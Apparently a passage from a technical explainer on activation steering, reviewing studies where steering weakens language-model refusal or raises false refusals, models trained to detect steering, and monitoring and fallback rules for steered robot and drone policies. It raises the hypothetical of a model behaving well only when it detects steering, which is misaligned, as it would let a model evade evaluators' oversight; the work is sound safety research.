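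A steered model can give harmful answers while its text remains fluent. In a separate test that steered layers 0 to 15 of Qwen3.5-27B, the StrongREJECT rate rose from 0.3% at strength 1 to 37.4% at strength 2.5, the most harmful setting, where many replies were still readable. The rate was zero at strength 5, but only four of the 313 replies were coherent at that strength.

"Broad misalignment" somewhat overstates these results. Both benchmarks measure whether the model complies with harmful requests, so the results show a loss of refusal across many subjects. The original work on emergent misalignment also used open-ended questions, which a model could answer harmfully without being asked for anything harmful.

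Vectors made without harmful training data can weaken refusal too. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) reports that ordinary contrastive vectors changed how often attempts to bypass a model's safeguards succeeded, especially in larger models. They also made models refuse harmless requests more often. Removing the part of a vector that affects refusal restored only some of the lost safety. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) treats the repair as constrained optimisation, searching for a vector that restores safety while keeping the intended effect and limiting false refusals.

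The percentages from language models do not apply to a small control policy. A lander policy does not refuse requests, and it outputs two engine commands for a single task. Its designer would also contrast successful flights with failed ones rather than train a copy on harmful examples. But the mechanism can carry over, because a direction computed from a narrow set of runs can alter activations that the policy also uses elsewhere. The drone collisions are more direct evidence of that danger. Robot policies built on language models may be closer to the cases that Cao and colleagues studied, though they did not test any.

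### When the steered system registers the intervention

Evaluators sometimes steer a language model during a safety test, for example to keep it from recognizing that it is being tested, and they usually assume that the model cannot detect the steering. Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, fine-tuned seven instruction-following models to report when someone had added a vector to their activations and to name the concept it encoded. They trained the models on vectors for 500 concepts and tested them on vectors for 121 others.

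The best model, Qwen 2.5 32B, detected 95.5% of the added vectors and named 71.2% of the concepts. The weakest detected 43.3% of the vectors. No model falsely reported a vector in the unsteered runs of this test. Without the special training, no model detected more than 8.1% of the vectors.

A simple statistical model explains why detection is possible. If normal activations have covariance $\Sigma$, a vector $v$ added at strength $\alpha$ stands out from their usual variation by

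$$\text{SNR}=\alpha\sqrt{v^\top\Sigma^{-1}v}.$$

Suppose two independent activations have standard deviations of 2 and 0.1. Adding 1 to each moves the first by half a standard deviation, which is hard to notice, but moves the second by ten. The trained models did not detect every direction equally well. In Gemma 2 9B, detection was about 90% for vectors similar to those in training but close to zero for random directions and principal components.

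Detecting the steering did not help the models resist it. In a test that steered five models towards wrong factual answers, the trained versions gave the intended wrong answer 4 to 25 percentage points more often than the originals. Strong steering often made the originals incoherent, whereas the trained versions stayed fluent and gave the wrong answer. The training also weakened refusal. Without any steering, Qwen 2.5 32B complied with 23% of harmful requests after training, compared with 1% before.

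Fonseca Rivera and Africa showed that models can learn to detect steering, so evaluators cannot assume that it always goes unnoticed. A model could behave well only when it detects steering, and evaluators would then learn little from the test about its unsteered behaviour. Fonseca Rivera and Africa did not observe this strategy. Evaluators can check for detection first and repeat the test with vectors found by different methods.

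That check needs control questions. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) reports that steering made Llama-3.1-8B more likely to answer "yes" when asked whether it detected an injected thought. Steering also made it more likely to answer "yes" to questions whose correct answer was "no", such as whether humans can breathe underwater, so the model had not detected anything in particular.

A system can also counteract steering without reporting it. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) documents cases in which language models recovered from irrelevant steering partway through an answer. A control policy can do something similar without awareness, because it responds to what it measures. If steering makes a robot walk faster and the policy has learned to hold a steady speed, the policy may slow the robot down again. An effect that fades while the edit stays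 the same size would be a sign of this.

### Operating rules

| Rule | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Limit the size of each edit | Tested; a limit alone did not prevent collisions |
| Monitor for activations that preceded known failures | Tested on drones |
| Monitor for unfamiliar activations | Tested in world models; only reasonable for a steered policy's hidden layers |
| Switch to a fallback controller | Tested in safety filters; only reasonable for other kinds of steering |
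| Log observations, edits and actions | Only reasonable |
| Set a point at which to retrain | Only reasonable |

Babu and colleagues observed that strong constant steering often made a robot's movements abrupt enough to disrupt its task, so it is worth limiting the size of edits. But small edits can still add up over an episode. In the formation experiment, Das and colleagues kept gains between 0.5 and 10 and offsets between −0.1 and 0.1. Under these limits, 98.5% of episodes were free of collisions when edits were chosen with one probability distribution, but none were when edits were chosen with another. Das and colleagues state that the limits guarantee neither safety nor stability.

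A monitor has to react early without raising too many false alarms. The drone classifier was about 98% accurate overall and 99.3% accurate on safe flights. If that 99.3% applied to each decision, a safe flight of 1,000 decisions would produce about seven false alarms, so it makes sense to wait for three flagged steps in a row before reacting. Training the classifier to flag the last 250 steps before a collision, rather than only the last 50, reduced collisions from 1,124 to 583.

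This classifier recognises only danger that resembles recorded collisions. To detect unfamiliar activations, a designer could measure their distance from the normal average $\mu$,

$$D(z)=\sqrt{(z-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu)},$$

before and after each edit. A large distance before the edit suggests an unfamiliar situation, while a large distance only afterwards suggests an extreme edit. The designer should set the alarm threshold using unsteered runs that played no part in estimating $\mu$ and $\Sigma$. A familiar activation can still precede a failure, just as a world model can make a confident prediction that is wrong.

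Switching steering off is a poor fallback if steering was masking a fault, because the frozen policy then runs alone in a situation it handles badly. The fallback should be a separate controller, such as one that lands a drone or stops an arm, and the designer should test it from the states in which the monitor is likely to trigger it.

The log should include the observation, the activations before and after the edit, the monitor's reading and the final action. With this record, engineers can replay an incident in simulation with steering on and off, and find out whether the frozen policy, the edit or the monitor caused it.

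Operators should decide when to retrain before deployment, while no one is under pressure to excuse a failure. For example, they might retrain if steered flights fail more than three times in 1,000, or if the same fault triggers steering in more than 5% of flights. By then the log will contain examples of a failure that may have been too rare to train on earlier. Retraining changes the latent space, so the designer must find new targets and directions, refit the monitor and repeat the tests before steering the new policy.
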